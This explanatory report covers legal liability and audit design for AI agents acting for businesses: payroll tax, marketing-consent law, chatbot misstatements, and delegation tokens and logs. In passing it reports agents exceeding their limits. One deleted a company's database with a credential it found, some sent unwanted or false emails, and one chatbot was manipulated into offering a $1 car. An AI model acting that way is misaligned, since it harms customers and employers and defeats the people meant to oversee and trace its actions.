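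According to The Tax Adviser (2012), a responsible person acts willfully if they pay other creditors while knowing that the tax is unpaid, or while recklessly disregarding that possibility. Good motives are not a defence. The law firm Klasing & Associates describes a doctor who learned that his practice had not paid its payroll tax and then lent the practice $100,000 to cover wages. The IRS assessed him personally for more than $4 million.

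Suppose the agent messages the distributor's finance chief that the bank has rejected the tax deposit. If she reads the message and then pays suppliers with money that could have covered the tax, she has acted willfully.

The answer is less certain if she never opens it. The IRS describes willfulness as including a person who "should have been" aware of the unpaid tax and was plainly indifferent to the law. But TaxConnections' *Wilfulness* treats lack of knowledge as a defence unless the person recklessly disregarded obvious or known risks. Leaving one message unread among 400 routine notices looks like carelessness, but it looks much more like recklessness if the agent had missed a deposit before, IRS letters were arriving, or she had set up a filter that archived the agent's alerts.

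Judges can disagree about what counts as reckless. In *Company Officers Weren't Reckless Regarding Trust Fund Tax Payment*, Judge Batchelder reviewed a ruling that the president and the chief executive of Eagle Trim owed about $533,000 each because they had recklessly disregarded the risk of unpaid tax. The appeals court held in 2017 that they had not been reckless.

Once the IRS has introduced evidence that section 6672 applies, a manager in this position must also prove that she was not responsible or did not act willfully. The agent's log could show when the agent sent the warning and whether she opened it. Her best protection is to check the government's payment system herself after each payday, which takes a few minutes and does not depend on the agent detecting its own failure.

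### Payroll agents on sale and their terms

Several large payroll companies now sell agents. ADP (2026) released one in April that looks for payroll variances and suggests corrections. Workday's *Meet Payroll Agent* (2026) shows an agent comparing one pay period with the last. Such comparisons might have caught the distributor's error in the first week, when pay fell, but not in the next 25, when pay was short by the same amount each week.

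Gusto, which sells payroll software to small businesses, launched an agent called Cofounder in June 2026. The launch announcement said that it "doesn't wait to be asked", but Gusto's help page says the agent always asks for approval before submitting payroll, even if the customer has told it to do other tasks without asking. However, one suggested automation approves the timesheets before that step. If the agent trims hours when it approves them, the person who approves the final run sees a total that matches the trimmed timesheets.

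Paychex, another payroll company, advises customers to divide tasks by risk. It puts routine payroll calculations in the lowest tier, which it says an agent can safely handle with limited oversight because mistakes are fully reversible. The figures in the system can be reversed, but an overtime calculation that is wrong on payday can already have created a claim for doubled damages.

The vendors' contracts leave most of the risk with the employer. Gusto's terms for Cofounder give the customer "sole responsibility" for how it sets up each automation and for the consequences of what the agent does. Gusto provides the product "as is", warns that its output may be wrong, and requires the customer to cover claims against Gusto that arise from the customer's automations. Gusto also denies that it is the customer's agent. Intuit's *U.S. Terms of Service* (2026), which cover QuickBooks, likewise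 make customers "solely responsible" for what results from their use of Intuit's digital assistants, and limit the company's total liability to the greater of $100 or 12 months' fees.

Gusto has separate terms for customers who connect their own AI agents through its command-line tool, which controls the payroll system with text commands. Under the version that took effect on 6 July (Gusto, 2026), valid credentials are "conclusive evidence of authorization", and the customer is responsible for all of an agent's actions, including those it didn't know about. The customer must also build in its own checks before an agent submits payroll or changes tax settings.

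If the customer reports a serious error within 72 hours of discovering it, Gusto will make commercially reasonable efforts to help reverse it. This promise does not cover a command that the customer's agent properly submitted within the limits the customer set, which would exclude many of the errors an agent is likely to make. Gusto accepts responsibility for carrying out commands accurately. The distributor could therefore blame Gusto if its agent had sent 46.5 hours for a worker and Gusto's system had paid 45, but not if the agent had sent 45. Either way, the worker could claim the missing pay from the distributor, because she never agreed to Gusto's terms.

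## Messages to customers: consent, spam law and false statements

In the distributor's third accident, its agent made 3,000 marketing calls in an AI-generated voice to people who had not agreed to receive them. As with unpaid wages, the business is responsible whether or not an employee chose whom to contact. Marketing rules differ by channel as well as by country, so the same offer may fall under different laws depending on whether the agent phones, texts or emails it.

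| Regime | Who answers for the message | Prior consent | Who proves consent | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US calls and texts | The caller, and often the business it calls for | Required for artificial voices, but only sometimes for texts | The caller | $500 per call, up to $1,500 if willful or knowing |
| US email | Anyone who originates, transmits or procures it | Not required, but recipients can opt out | Not applicable | Penalties above $50,000 per email; recipients cannot sue |
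| Canadian email and texts | Anyone who sends it, or causes or permits someone to send it | Required, express or implied | The sender | Up to C$10 million for a company, C$1 million for an individual |
| UK email and texts | Anyone who transmits or instigates it | Required for individuals, except some existing customers | The sender | Up to £17.5 million or, if higher, 4 percent of worldwide turnover |

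### Consent to calls and texts in the United States

The main US statute on unwanted calls is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) writes the detailed rules under it. Section 227(b) requires callers to have the called party's prior express consent before using an autodialer or "an artificial or prerecorded voice" for non-emergency calls to a mobile phone. Orrick's *FCC ruling determines AI calls are subject to TCPA regulations* (2024) notes that the Act also restricts artificial-voice calls to home lines, with some exceptions.

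Under the FCC's rules, the consent a business needs depends on the call:

- An employee who dials a customer and talks to them generally needs no prior consent, unless the number is on the National Do Not Call Registry or the customer has asked the company to stop.
- An artificial voice that gives information, such as a delivery time, needs *prior express consent*. Customers usually give it by supplying their number for that purpose.
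- An artificial voice that advertises something needs *prior express written consent*. This is a signed agreement that identifies the seller and the number and clearly discloses that the seller may use such a voice. A ticked box on a web form can be the signature, but the seller may not make consent a condition of purchase.

In February 2024 the FCC ruled that artificial voices "encompass current AI technologies that generate human voices". According to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA "Artificial or Prerecorded Voice" Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024), the TCPA restrictions apply even when a live employee controls the voice and makes it sound like their own, so a business can't avoid them by having someone supervise the agent's calls. *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), an alert from the law firm Wiley, points out that AI robocalls remain legal if the caller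 follows the same rules as for any recording, although press releases announced that the FCC had made them illegal.

Two decisions in 2025 reduced the FCC's power over these rules. In January a federal appeals court struck down a rule that would have limited each written consent to a single seller. Comparison websites had been using one ticked box to authorise calls from dozens of companies. In June the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that trial courts hearing private TCPA suits must interpret the Act for themselves, though they should give the FCC's reading appropriate respect.

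The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, used that freedom in February 2026 when it held in *Bradford v. Sovereign Pest Control* that consent to a recorded marketing call may be oral. The court reasoned that the Act requires "express" consent and does not mention writing (Holland & Knight (2026)). A business that calls nationally still has to collect written consent, since courts elsewhere may continue to follow the FCC.

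A caller could also ask a court to reject the 2024 ruling on AI voices, arguing that Congress was thinking of recordings that play the same message to everyone, whereas an AI agent listens and answers. This argument is weak because speech synthesisers already existed in 1991, when Congress passed the law, and "artificial" is an ordinary word for a computer-generated voice.

Texts have no voice, so section 227(b) covers them only if an autodialer sends them. The statute defines an autodialer as a device that uses "a random or sequential number generator" to store or produce the numbers it dials (quoted in Congressional Research Service, *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts*, 2026). In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), Facebook kept texting login alerts to a man who had no Facebook account. The Supreme Court ruled against him because Facebook's system texted stored numbers and did not generate them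 randomly or in sequence. An AI agent that texts people from a customer file is not an autodialer either, however sophisticated it is.

The main federal limit on such texts is the Do Not Call Registry. Section 227(c)(5) lets people sue if they receive more than one unlawful "telephone call" in 12 months, and courts disagree about whether a text is a call. In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit held in *Steidinger v. Blackstone Medical Services* that a text is not a call, because in 1991 people understood a telephone call to be a voice communication (TCPAWorld's *Texts Aren't Calls* (2026)). The decision applies in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, and Eichhorn and Desilme (2026) warn that state laws on marketing texts still apply there. In April a federal court in Arizona had reached the opposite conclusion (Orrick's *Court rejects argument that Telephone Consumer Protection Act does not cover text*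 (2026)). The plaintiff in that case alleged that a convenience store chain and its marketing company had sent him 350 texts, although his number had been on the registry since 2004.

### Who made the call

A business that hires someone else to make calls may still be liable for them. In 2013 the FCC concluded that ordinary agency law applies, so a seller is liable for a telemarketer's unlawful calls if it controls the telemarketer, has given it apparent authority, or knowingly accepts the benefit of the calls. In *Krakauer v. Dish Network*, a jury held the satellite television company responsible for 51,119 calls by a dealer that sold its service. In 2019 an appeals court upheld damages of about $61 million.

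A court does not need vicarious liability to hold a distributor liable for a call that the distributor's own software places from its account. An AI agent is a tool, so the distributor made the call itself. It is harder to say whether a vendor that runs the calling service also made the call.

The FCC considered a similar question about phone apps in 2015. It treated TextMe's users as the callers because they chose which friends to invite to the app and pressed a button to send the invitations. It treated Glide as the caller because Glide sent invitations to everyone in a user's address book with little or no input from the user. A vendor resembles TextMe if its agent follows the distributor's call list, but looks much more like Glide if the agent picks the recipients, writes the message and decides when to call.

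*Lowry v. OpenAI* extends the idea to developers. A Virginia consumer seeks to hold OpenAI liable for marketing texts from the company Fresh Start Group. TCPAWorld's *OPENAI LIABLE FOR ROBOCALLS/TEXTS* (2025) puts the theoretical exposure at over a trillion dollars, because the proposed class includes everyone on the registry who received marketing generated on an OpenAI platform without consenting to it. TCPAWorld expects such a broad class to fail but thinks the claim may have some merit if OpenAI knew or should have known how customers were using its products. Under the FCC's reasoning about apps, a developer that only supplies a model and has no part in choosing recipients has a good defence.

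### Withdrawing consent

For years, people could withdraw consent in any reasonable way, and a business had to recognise the request however they phrased it. *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes* (2026), another alert from Wiley, sets out the rules that took effect on 25 November 2026. A caller may now designate one of these as the only way to withdraw consent, if it clearly discloses the method in the call or text:

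- an automated voice or key-press option during the call;
- a reply to a text with a standard word such as "stop" or "unsubscribe";
- a website or phone number that the caller provides.

A caller that designates no opt-out method must still honour any reasonable request to opt out. The effect of a request depends on the message that prompted it. If a customer opts out of delivery reminders, the business may keep sending fraud alerts. If a customer opts out in response to a marketing call, that ends consent to all future marketing calls from that business.

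The FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), a September draft of the order, explains that marketing calls in an artificial voice must still offer an automated way to opt out during the call. It also restates the existing deadline of ten business days for honouring an opt-out request. Banks and consumer advocates have jointly proposed reducing the deadline to seven.

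A business that uses a conversational agent may still need to understand ordinary speech, even though these rules seem to remove that need. If the distributor designates the automated voice option and the agent is that voice, a person who tells it "please don't ring me again" has arguably used the designated method. Courts may also decline to follow the FCC. Before 2015, federal appeals courts had already allowed people to withdraw consent under the general law of consent, without relying on any FCC rule about methods. After *McLaughlin*, a court could return to that reasoning and give effect to a clear request that the FCC's rules would let a business ignore.

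### Email under CAN-SPAM

For email, by contrast, the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 allows a business to send marketing to strangers until they opt out. Each email must have honest sender and subject lines, identify itself as an advertisement, and include a postal address and a working way to opt out. After someone opts out, the business has ten business days to stop sending them marketing.

The Act applies to anyone who "initiates" a commercial email, which means to originate it, transmit it or procure someone else to do so. To "procure" is to intentionally pay or induce "another person" to initiate the message on one's behalf. Several companies may initiate the same email.

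Suppose the distributor tells its agent to win back lapsed customers, expecting a list of suggestions, and the agent emails 5,000 people. "Procure" fits poorly because its definition requires intent, and the distributor did not intend anyone to send the emails. The agent is also not another person. But the distributor probably originated the emails, since they came from its own software and account, and the words "originate" and "transmit" carry no intent requirement. A business that runs its own agent therefore finds it harder to deny responsibility than one that hires a marketing firm.

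If the vendor's service sends the emails, the distributor may have procured them. Paying a company to send marketing in general induces it to initiate the particular messages, so the distributor does not have to order each one. The distributor is in a better position if it bought a service to answer support requests and the service began sending promotions, since it never paid for marketing. Courts have found the boundary difficult even with human marketers. In *United States v. Cyberheat* (2007), a federal court in Arizona declined to decide before trial whether an adult-website company had procured emails sent by affiliates that earned money by bringing it customers.

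The vendor may also be liable. The Act exempts "routine conveyance", such as an email provider's automatic delivery of a customer's messages, but only if another person identified the recipients or provided their addresses. A vendor whose agent finds the addresses could lose that exemption.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and internet access providers can enforce the CAN-SPAM Act, but recipients cannot sue under it. Penalties fall far below the maximum of more than $50,000 per email. In 2024 the security-camera company Verkada agreed to pay $2.95 million, or about ten cents per email, over allegations that included sending more than 30 million marketing emails without proper ways to opt out.

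### Canada's "cause or permit" and the UK's "instigate"

Canada's anti-spam law, in force since 2014, forbids anyone to send, or "cause or permit" someone else to send, a commercial email or text without the recipient's consent. Consent may be implied, for example from a purchase in the previous two years or an inquiry in the previous six months. Whoever relies on consent must prove it.

The Canadian wording fits AI agents better than "procure" does. A business that gives an agent an email account and a marketing goal has at least permitted the emails it sends, even if nobody intended a particular one. However, the business is not liable if it proves that it exercised due diligence to prevent the violation. The distributor could offer evidence that it had tested the agent, blocked it from emailing anyone without a recorded consent, and reviewed samples of its messages. Instructing the agent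 to "comply with all spam laws" would be weak evidence on its own, because the agent could still misjudge who has consented.

Directors and officers are personally liable if they directed, authorised, assented to, acquiesced in or participated in a violation. In 2019 the Canadian regulator imposed a C$100,000 penalty on Brian Conley, former chief executive of nCrowd, over the company's emails. A manager who learns that an agent is emailing strangers and leaves it running has arguably acquiesced.

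The UK's Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations of 2003 forbid a business to "transmit" marketing emails or texts to individuals without consent, or to "instigate" their transmission. A business may write to existing customers about similar products without consent if it gave them an easy way to refuse when it collected their details and does so again in every message. In *Microsoft v McDonald* (2006), the High Court in London held that instigating requires some positive encouragement beyond making the message possible.

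On that test, a business that asks an agent to increase sales has probably encouraged marketing in general, while one that asks it to correct addresses in a database has not. The second business may still be liable for transmitting the messages, because they came from its own system. Whether a business instigated the messages matters more when a vendor or outside marketer sends them. In a claim for compensation, a business can also defend itself by proving that it took reasonable care.

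### How agents get consent wrong

A customer file rarely records consent in a form that an agent can safely interpret. In *Bradford*, the customer wrote his mobile number on a pest-control agreement and later said he did so in case the company needed to contact him, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *The Fifth Circuit Says You Can't Write "Written" Into the TCPA* (2026). The court found that this was sufficient consent for prerecorded calls during the agreement. An agent that generalises from this case might treat every phone number in the file as permission to advertise. Outside the Fifth Circuit, a number given this way would probably permit only calls about the pest-control service.

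A useful consent record contains the exact wording the customer agreed to, the date, the phone number or address, the channel, and the seller's name. The software should block a message if any of these is missing, instead of letting the agent infer it. Phone numbers also get reassigned, and the previous owner's consent does not bind the new owner. The FCC runs a database of reassigned numbers that businesses can check before calling.

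The FTC's Telemarketing Sales Rule requires many sellers that call consumers to keep consent records and details of each call for five years. They must also keep a copy of each "unique prerecorded message". This was easy when a campaign used one recording, but an AI agent may phrase the offer differently every time. The safest way to comply is therefore to record every call, subject to state laws that require the other person's permission.

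Agents can also miss an opt-out that uses none of the standard words, such as "We've moved to another supplier, so there's no need to keep in touch." If the agent classifies this as news about the customer and schedules a follow-up, the business may have breached its duty to stop messaging. People can make this mistake too, but an agent that handles all the company's messages will repeat it with every customer who phrases the request that way.

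Switching from text to voice is especially risky because an agent may treat it as a minor tactical choice. Suppose a customer ignores three texts that the distributor could lawfully send from its stored list. The agent needs her prior express written consent before it phones her in a generated voice. Attaching audio to a text does not necessarily require the same consent. The Ninth Circuit held in January 2026 that a text containing a video is not an artificial-voice call if the recipient has to play the video (Kelley Drye's *TCPA Tracker* (2026)).

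Agents can also find people who were never in the customer file. In AI Village, an experiment run by the nonprofit Sage, AI agents pursue open-ended goals. Sage reported in 2025 that Claude agents had sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks, many of which contained false claims. On Christmas Day, an agent asked to perform acts of kindness emailed an unwanted thank-you note to the programmer Rob Pike. The developer Simon Willison worked out that the agent had found Pike's address in the technical data behind a public code contribution. Sage's agents were not selling anything, but a sales agent could find addresses the same way. CAN-SPAM imposes heavier sanctions for some unlawful emails sent to addresses that software harvested from websites.

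Agents on personal devices can also send unwanted messages. Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that after an engineer connected the OpenClaw agent to his iMessage account, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and sent others to people in his contacts.

### Lawsuits over AI callers

Consumer-protection suits in US federal courts reached a ten-year high in 2025, partly because of telemarketing disputes, and Lex Machina, a legal analytics company, found no sign of a slowdown as AI tools prompt more grievances (Law360's *FCRA, TCPA Drive Consumer Protection Suits To 10-Year High*). Several recent suits concern artificial voices:

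- Mortgage One, a Michigan lender, faces a suit filed in February 2026 over refinancing offers in a synthetic or recorded voice. Inman's *Class Action Accuses Lender Of Unsolicited AI-Generated Cold Calls* (2026) reports the allegation that the lender or telemarketers acting for it made the calls.
- In November, plaintiffs in Washington and Illinois sued over voice calls selling Allstate insurance. Levine (2026), in *Allstate Sued Over AI-Voice Insurance Sales Calls*, notes that they accuse both Allstate and companies calling for it.
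- Another November suit accuses Credit One Bank of calling people who were not its customers, and of continuing after they asked it to stop (Richards (2026), in *Credit One called noncustomers with a prerecorded AI voice*).
- Even law firms are defendants. Law360's *Mass Tort Firms Hit With Suit Over AI Solicitation Calls* describes a Texas case against three affiliated firms that allegedly used AI-generated calls to find clients.

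These are allegations, and some of the complaints do not distinguish an AI voice from an ordinary recording. The plaintiffs don't need to make that distinction under section 227(b), because calls using either require consent. It may matter if a defendant challenges the FCC's 2024 ruling.

In September 2026 the FCC also invited comments on a petition from the advocacy group Club for Growth to allow political robocalls to mobile phones without prior consent, including calls in AI-generated voices. Rouzer (2026), in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, objected that this would lead to more unwanted calls and could spread deepfakes of recognisable voices. Such an exemption would not cover the distributor's calls, which were advertisements.

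### When the agent tells customers something false

Consent rules determine whether a business may contact someone, but even a message the customer wanted can cause a loss if it is wrong. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. It also linked to a page with the actual policy, which did not allow the discount after travel. Moffatt applied after he flew, and the airline refused to give him the discount.

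The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove five things:

- Air Canada owed him a duty of care.
- Its statement was untrue or misleading.
- It made the statement negligently.
- He reasonably relied on it.
- He lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for information from its chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He reasoned that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and a customer had no reason to know that one part of the site was more accurate than another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

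The decision is well known and its reasoning is consistent with the tool theory, but it has limited authority. The tribunal's rulings do not bind courts. Air Canada also filed no evidence about how it had built or checked the chatbot, so the tribunal did not have to decide what reasonable care requires. A company that had tested its agent thoroughly might argue that the false answer was not negligent.

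Moffatt's claim also depended on reasonable reliance. In December 2023 a user told a California car dealer's chatbot to agree with everything he said, then got it to agree to sell him a large SUV for $1. He could hardly claim to have relied on that answer, and the law of mistake would defeat a contract claim because he knew the dealer did not mean to sell at that price.

Contract law may give customers a better claim when an agent makes a promise than when it misstates a fact. If the distributor's agent writes "order today and we will refund 10 percent", and a customer orders, the refund may be a term of the contract, which the customer could enforce without proving that the distributor was careless. Under UETA, an individual can contract with an electronic agent, so the distributor would have difficulty avoiding the offer unless it was an obvious error.

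Courts elsewhere have reached different results, largely because the cases involved different kinds of business. In 2024 a regional court in Kiel, Germany, held a publisher of company information liable after its software wrongly reported that a firm faced deletion from the register for lack of assets. The lack of human involvement did not excuse the publisher. In 2025 a Hamburg court issued an interim order against xAI over a false claim by its Grok chatbot about the funding of a campaign group.

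A Chinese user sued an AI developer for 9,999 yuan after its model gave him incorrect information about a university and generated a promise to pay him 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. The Hangzhou Internet Court rejected the claim, holding that the model could not express an intention on the company's behalf and that the company had taken reasonable precautions, including warnings. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court also ruled for the developer after ChatGPT produced a false statement that a radio host had embezzled money. The journalist who received the statement had seen warnings about errors and did not believe it.

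These developers offered general-purpose assistants, while Air Canada's chatbot answered questions about the airline itself. A customer has much better reason to trust a company's own agent about that company's refunds. *Moffatt* is therefore probably a better guide to the distributor's position than the Chinese or Georgia decisions. In the United States, the distributor may also face claims under consumer-protection law, and the FTC does not have to prove that a company intended to deceive.

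### The 3,000 calls

Assume that each of the 3,000 people received one call on a mobile phone. The TCPA does not require fault for the basic award, so a careful company owes the same as a careless one:

3,000 × $500 = $1.5 million

If the distributor violated the Act "willfully or knowingly", the court may triple the award, to $4.5 million. One class action could include all 3,000 claims. The distributor would have to prove any consent it relied on, so gaps in its records would count against it.

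Courts disagree about what "willfully or knowingly" means. Some require only that the defendant deliberately made the calls, while others require that it knew, or had reason to know, that the calls were unlawful. Both tests are hard to apply when an AI agent decides to call. Under the first test, the plaintiffs would argue that the distributor deliberately deployed software that could phone people, and the distributor would answer that nobody there decided to make these calls. Under the second, the court has to look for someone who knew that consent was missing.

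The agent cannot be that person. As with false accounting entries, a line in the agent's notes such as "no consent on file, proceeding anyway" does not count as the company's knowledge unless an employee reads it. If no manager had any warning, $1.5 million is the more likely award.

A complaint could change that partway through. Suppose a manager reads one after the first 800 calls and leaves the agent running. The court might award $500 for each of those calls and $1,500 for each of the remaining 2,200:

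(800 × $500) + (2,200 × $1,500) = $3.7 million

If the complaint reaches only the agent, the distributor has a better argument against tripled damages. Under section 15 of UETA, a business can receive an electronic record "even if no individual is aware of its receipt". By analogy, a request to the agent to stop calling should count as a request to the company, so a second call to that person would be unlawful. But receiving a message doesn't mean the company knew what it said, so the plaintiffs would have to argue that the distributor was reckless to let an agent handle complaints about its own calls without passing any to a person.

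If the vendor ran the campaign under the distributor's control, and the vendor's staff saw that the AI agent was ignoring consent, agency law could also attribute their knowledge to the distributor. In *Krakauer*, the court tripled a jury award of $400 per call because Dish knew of its dealer's earlier violations and did little to stop them. A vendor that merely licensed the software would probably not be the distributor's agent, so its knowledge would not be attributed to the distributor.

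The accountant, whose login the agent used, is unlikely to owe anything if she did not know about the calls. People who take part in illegal calling face more risk, because individuals as well as companies can be liable. According to Duane Morris' *Nevada Federal Court Certifies A $3 Million Dollar TCPA Class Action*, a federal court allowed a class action to proceed against a single realtor. A sales manager who set up the campaign and skipped the consent check would be a more plausible defendant than the accountant.

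Finally, the distributor could argue that the total is so large that it violates due process. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), the Ninth Circuit accepted that a total award can be large enough to do so, and told a trial court to reconsider an award of $925 million for about 1.85 million calls. The argument would probably fail against an award of $1.5 million for 3,000 calls, which uses the same rate of $500 per call but is less than 0.2% of the ViSalus total.

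## Tracing an action back through credentials and logs

The distributor's ledger shows the accountant creating, approving and paying the $480,000 order, although she may have done none of these things. A court can attribute the order to the company without knowing who or what placed it, but it is harder to decide whether a manager had allowed the purchase, whether anybody knew the price, or whether the vendor's software or the distributor's instructions were at fault. To answer those questions, an investigator has to trace the payment back to a person through every program that handled it.

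### From a manager to the bank

Suppose a purchasing manager tells the distributor's agent to clear the week's invoices. This invoice agent hands payments to a second agent, a *sub-agent* that the vendor built for the purpose. The payment agent uses a *tool*, in this case a small program that connects it to the bank, and the bank sends the money:

manager → invoice agent → payment agent → bank connector → bank

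Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, describe a similar chain, which may also include a person's approval along the way.

Each step is usually recorded in a different place. The vendor may hold the manager's instruction and the messages between the two agents, while the distributor holds the ledger and the bank holds the payment order. The bank's record shows only the login that sent the order. An investigator who starts there has to match the order to the payment agent's activity, then to the invoice agent's request, then to the manager's instruction. If one match fails, she can only infer the earlier steps.

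### When the agent borrows a login

The last step in tracing the distributor's action fails because the agent used the accountant's login. *Impersonation* of this kind is common. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes agents that operate a website as its user would, so the agent's actions cannot be distinguished from the user's at the outside service.

Software usually gets access to an account through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one program access to an account at another service without sharing a password. The program receives a *token*, a piece of data that it presents with each request. OAuth's designers had in mind cases such as a calendar service reading a traveller's itinerary from an airline. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that companies that apply OAuth to agents unchanged end up either letting the agent reuse the person's own token, which hides the agent's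 involvement, or giving it a permanent key with very broad access.

Credentials with broad permissions are a risk even when nobody meant to give them to an agent. PocketOS, a software company, lost its database when an agent found a credential and used it to delete the database. The service receiving the command could confirm that the credential was valid, but not that anyone had asked the agent to use it. The best protection is to issue credentials that work only for one agent and one task and expire when the task ends, so that an agent can't use any others it finds.

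Few companies are close to giving each agent its own identity. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) reports that software identities outnumber human ones by more than 80 to 1 in business systems. A company also cannot give an identity to an agent it doesn't know exists, and Blycha and colleagues believe that most organisations now have agents running without official approval, often without their directors' knowledge.

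### When one agent hands work to another

The chain can also break in the middle. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent delegates a task to a second agent, which picks an outside add-on, and the add-on requests sensitive data. The log shows the second agent's request, but not who started the task or that that agent chose the add-on by itself.

Kurtz and Krawiecka regard every such handover as a possible gap in accountability, because agents pass along instructions and credentials that other systems rarely verify. They also point out that a series of permitted steps can produce a result nobody approved. The distributor might allow one agent to update suppliers' bank details and another to pay approved invoices. If the first agent changes an account number because of a forged email, the second pays a thief, and both agents' logs show only permitted actions.

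OAuth has an extension, called token exchange, that can keep the names together. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) explains how it works. The agent obtains a token for the user and swaps it at the company's login server for a new one that names both of them in separate fields. Each further agent adds another layer inside the token. When the payment reached the distributor's gateway, the checkpoint between its agents and other systems, the token would read roughly as follows:

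| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| User | Purchasing manager |
| Agent now acting | Payment agent |
| Agent that passed on the task | Invoice agent |

The login server signs the whole token, so an agent can't remove a name without invalidating the token. The most common setup mistake is telling the server to look for the gateway's name in the user's original token, when it should check that the token was meant for the agent's own application.

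A token like this identifies everyone in the chain but doesn't record what each asked the next to do. If the manager wrote "check these invoices" and the invoice agent told the payment agent to "pay these invoices", the token would still name all three correctly, so an investigator also needs the messages between them.

### Authenticated delegation, step by step

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a fuller record, which they call authenticated delegation. It should let an outside service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent acts for, and what that person has allowed. They build it from OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons. The distributor would use it like this:

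1. The manager logs in through an *identity provider*, such as Google or the company's own login system, which issues a signed token that identifies her.
2. She registers the agent with the provider, and the agent gets a token of its own. This contains a unique identifier and can also describe what the agent is able to do and where it tends to fail. A vendor's software could register each new agent automatically.
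3. She signs a *delegation token*, which refers to the other two tokens and sets out the agent's limits, an expiry date and a way to cancel the permission. It can also give an address to which services report what the agent did.
4. The agent presents these tokens to the bank, which checks the signatures, confirms that the permission is still in force and compares the request with the limits.

If the manager had capped payments at $50,000, the bank would have refused the $480,000 order. The agent's misreading of the invoice would not have mattered, because the agent could not have changed the limit. Payment mandates apply the same kind of limit to purchases.

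Writing the agent's limits is the hard part. Ordinary language is easiest for people, as in "pay our regular suppliers", but South and colleagues consider it too ambiguous to rely on alone. They would use a model to turn the sentence into exact rules, such as a list of suppliers and a maximum amount, which the manager then corrects and approves. She might miss an error in a long list of rules. Asking her to approve every unusual action can also fail, because people who receive too many requests start to approve them without reading them.

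When an action warrants a user's approval, the agent should not be the one to present the request to the user. *AI Identity* describes a procedure in which the agent asks the identity provider for permission, the provider sends a prompt to the user's registered phone, and the agent gets its token only after the user agrees. A prompt showing "$480,000 to this supplier" would have given the manager a good chance of stopping the payment.

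Limits on an agent's permissions also have to hold when it passes a request to another agent. South and colleagues imagine a project-management agent that asks an accounting agent for financial data. The accounting agent replies with exactly what it understands the permission to cover, such as read-only access to the amounts and vendor names in one dataset, and either the user or the first agent approves it. The user's approval is much better evidence of what the user allowed, since the first agent may have misunderstood the user.

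*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) proposes stricter rules. A service would have to check the entire chain of handovers, and no agent could pass on more permission than it received. The proposal also recommends time limits and lets companies cap the number of handovers.

Cancelling a permission is complicated when people share an agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a design called VERA that cancels a single link between a person and an agent. If two managers use the payment agent and one leaves the company, the agent loses that manager's permission but can keep working for the other.

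South and colleagues expect these records to have legal value. A supplier that can verify an agent's authority has less need to rely on appearances, and they compare the framework to the security procedures that UETA encourages parties to agree on. How much the records help the distributor depends on the limit it set. The supplier would have had warning from a $50,000 limit, but a $500,000 limit would be excellent evidence in its favour.

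Nian and colleagues note that delegation tokens cover only the moment of authorisation. A token shows what the agent was allowed to do, so an investigator still needs a log to find out what it did.

### The state of the standards

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency whose security guidance many businesses follow, is at an early stage of its work on agent identity and authorization. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues) asked the public how to identify agents, how to handle authority that one party exercises for another, and how to tie an agent's action to a person's approval. The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

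NIST plans to build a working example from existing standards and commercial products, then publish a practical guide. In mid-November it was still collecting comments and had not yet published a draft description of the project (NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, where SI stands for "super intelligence"). It has published blog posts, including *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), on the need for a strong identity foundation, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). NIST considers many of the problems "the same issues that have plagued identity management systems for decades".

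The project will first cover agents that a business runs on its own systems and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later. That would help the distributor control its invoice agent, but it wouldn't help the supplier decide whether to trust an agent that sends it an order.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has published a specification for token exchange, but its work on agents is less advanced. *AI Identity* found no widely used token format that carries a full, verifiable chain of delegation, and described the IETF draft on the subject as at an early stage. Another draft, from 2026, proposes a format for agents' audit trails. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and most never become standards.

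The World Wide Web Consortium's verifiable credentials are another approach. They let an agent prove one fact, such as its spending limit, without revealing everything else about its user. South and colleagues think these credentials protect privacy better than OpenID Connect, but the credentials lack the same range of tested software for renewing and cancelling permissions. A company that buys an agent today can therefore ask the vendor for token exchange and separate agent identities, but no finished standard yet covers the whole chain.

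### A log that reveals changes

A delegation record is of little use if someone can alter the log of what happened next. A *hash-linked log* reveals such changes. It uses a hash function, which turns any data into a short string of characters called a hash. Changing even one digit of the data changes the hash, and finding two pieces of data with the same hash is practically impossible.

Each log entry includes the hash of the one before it. The program then calculates a hash for the new entry:

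hash of entry 3 = H(contents of entry 3 + hash of entry 2)

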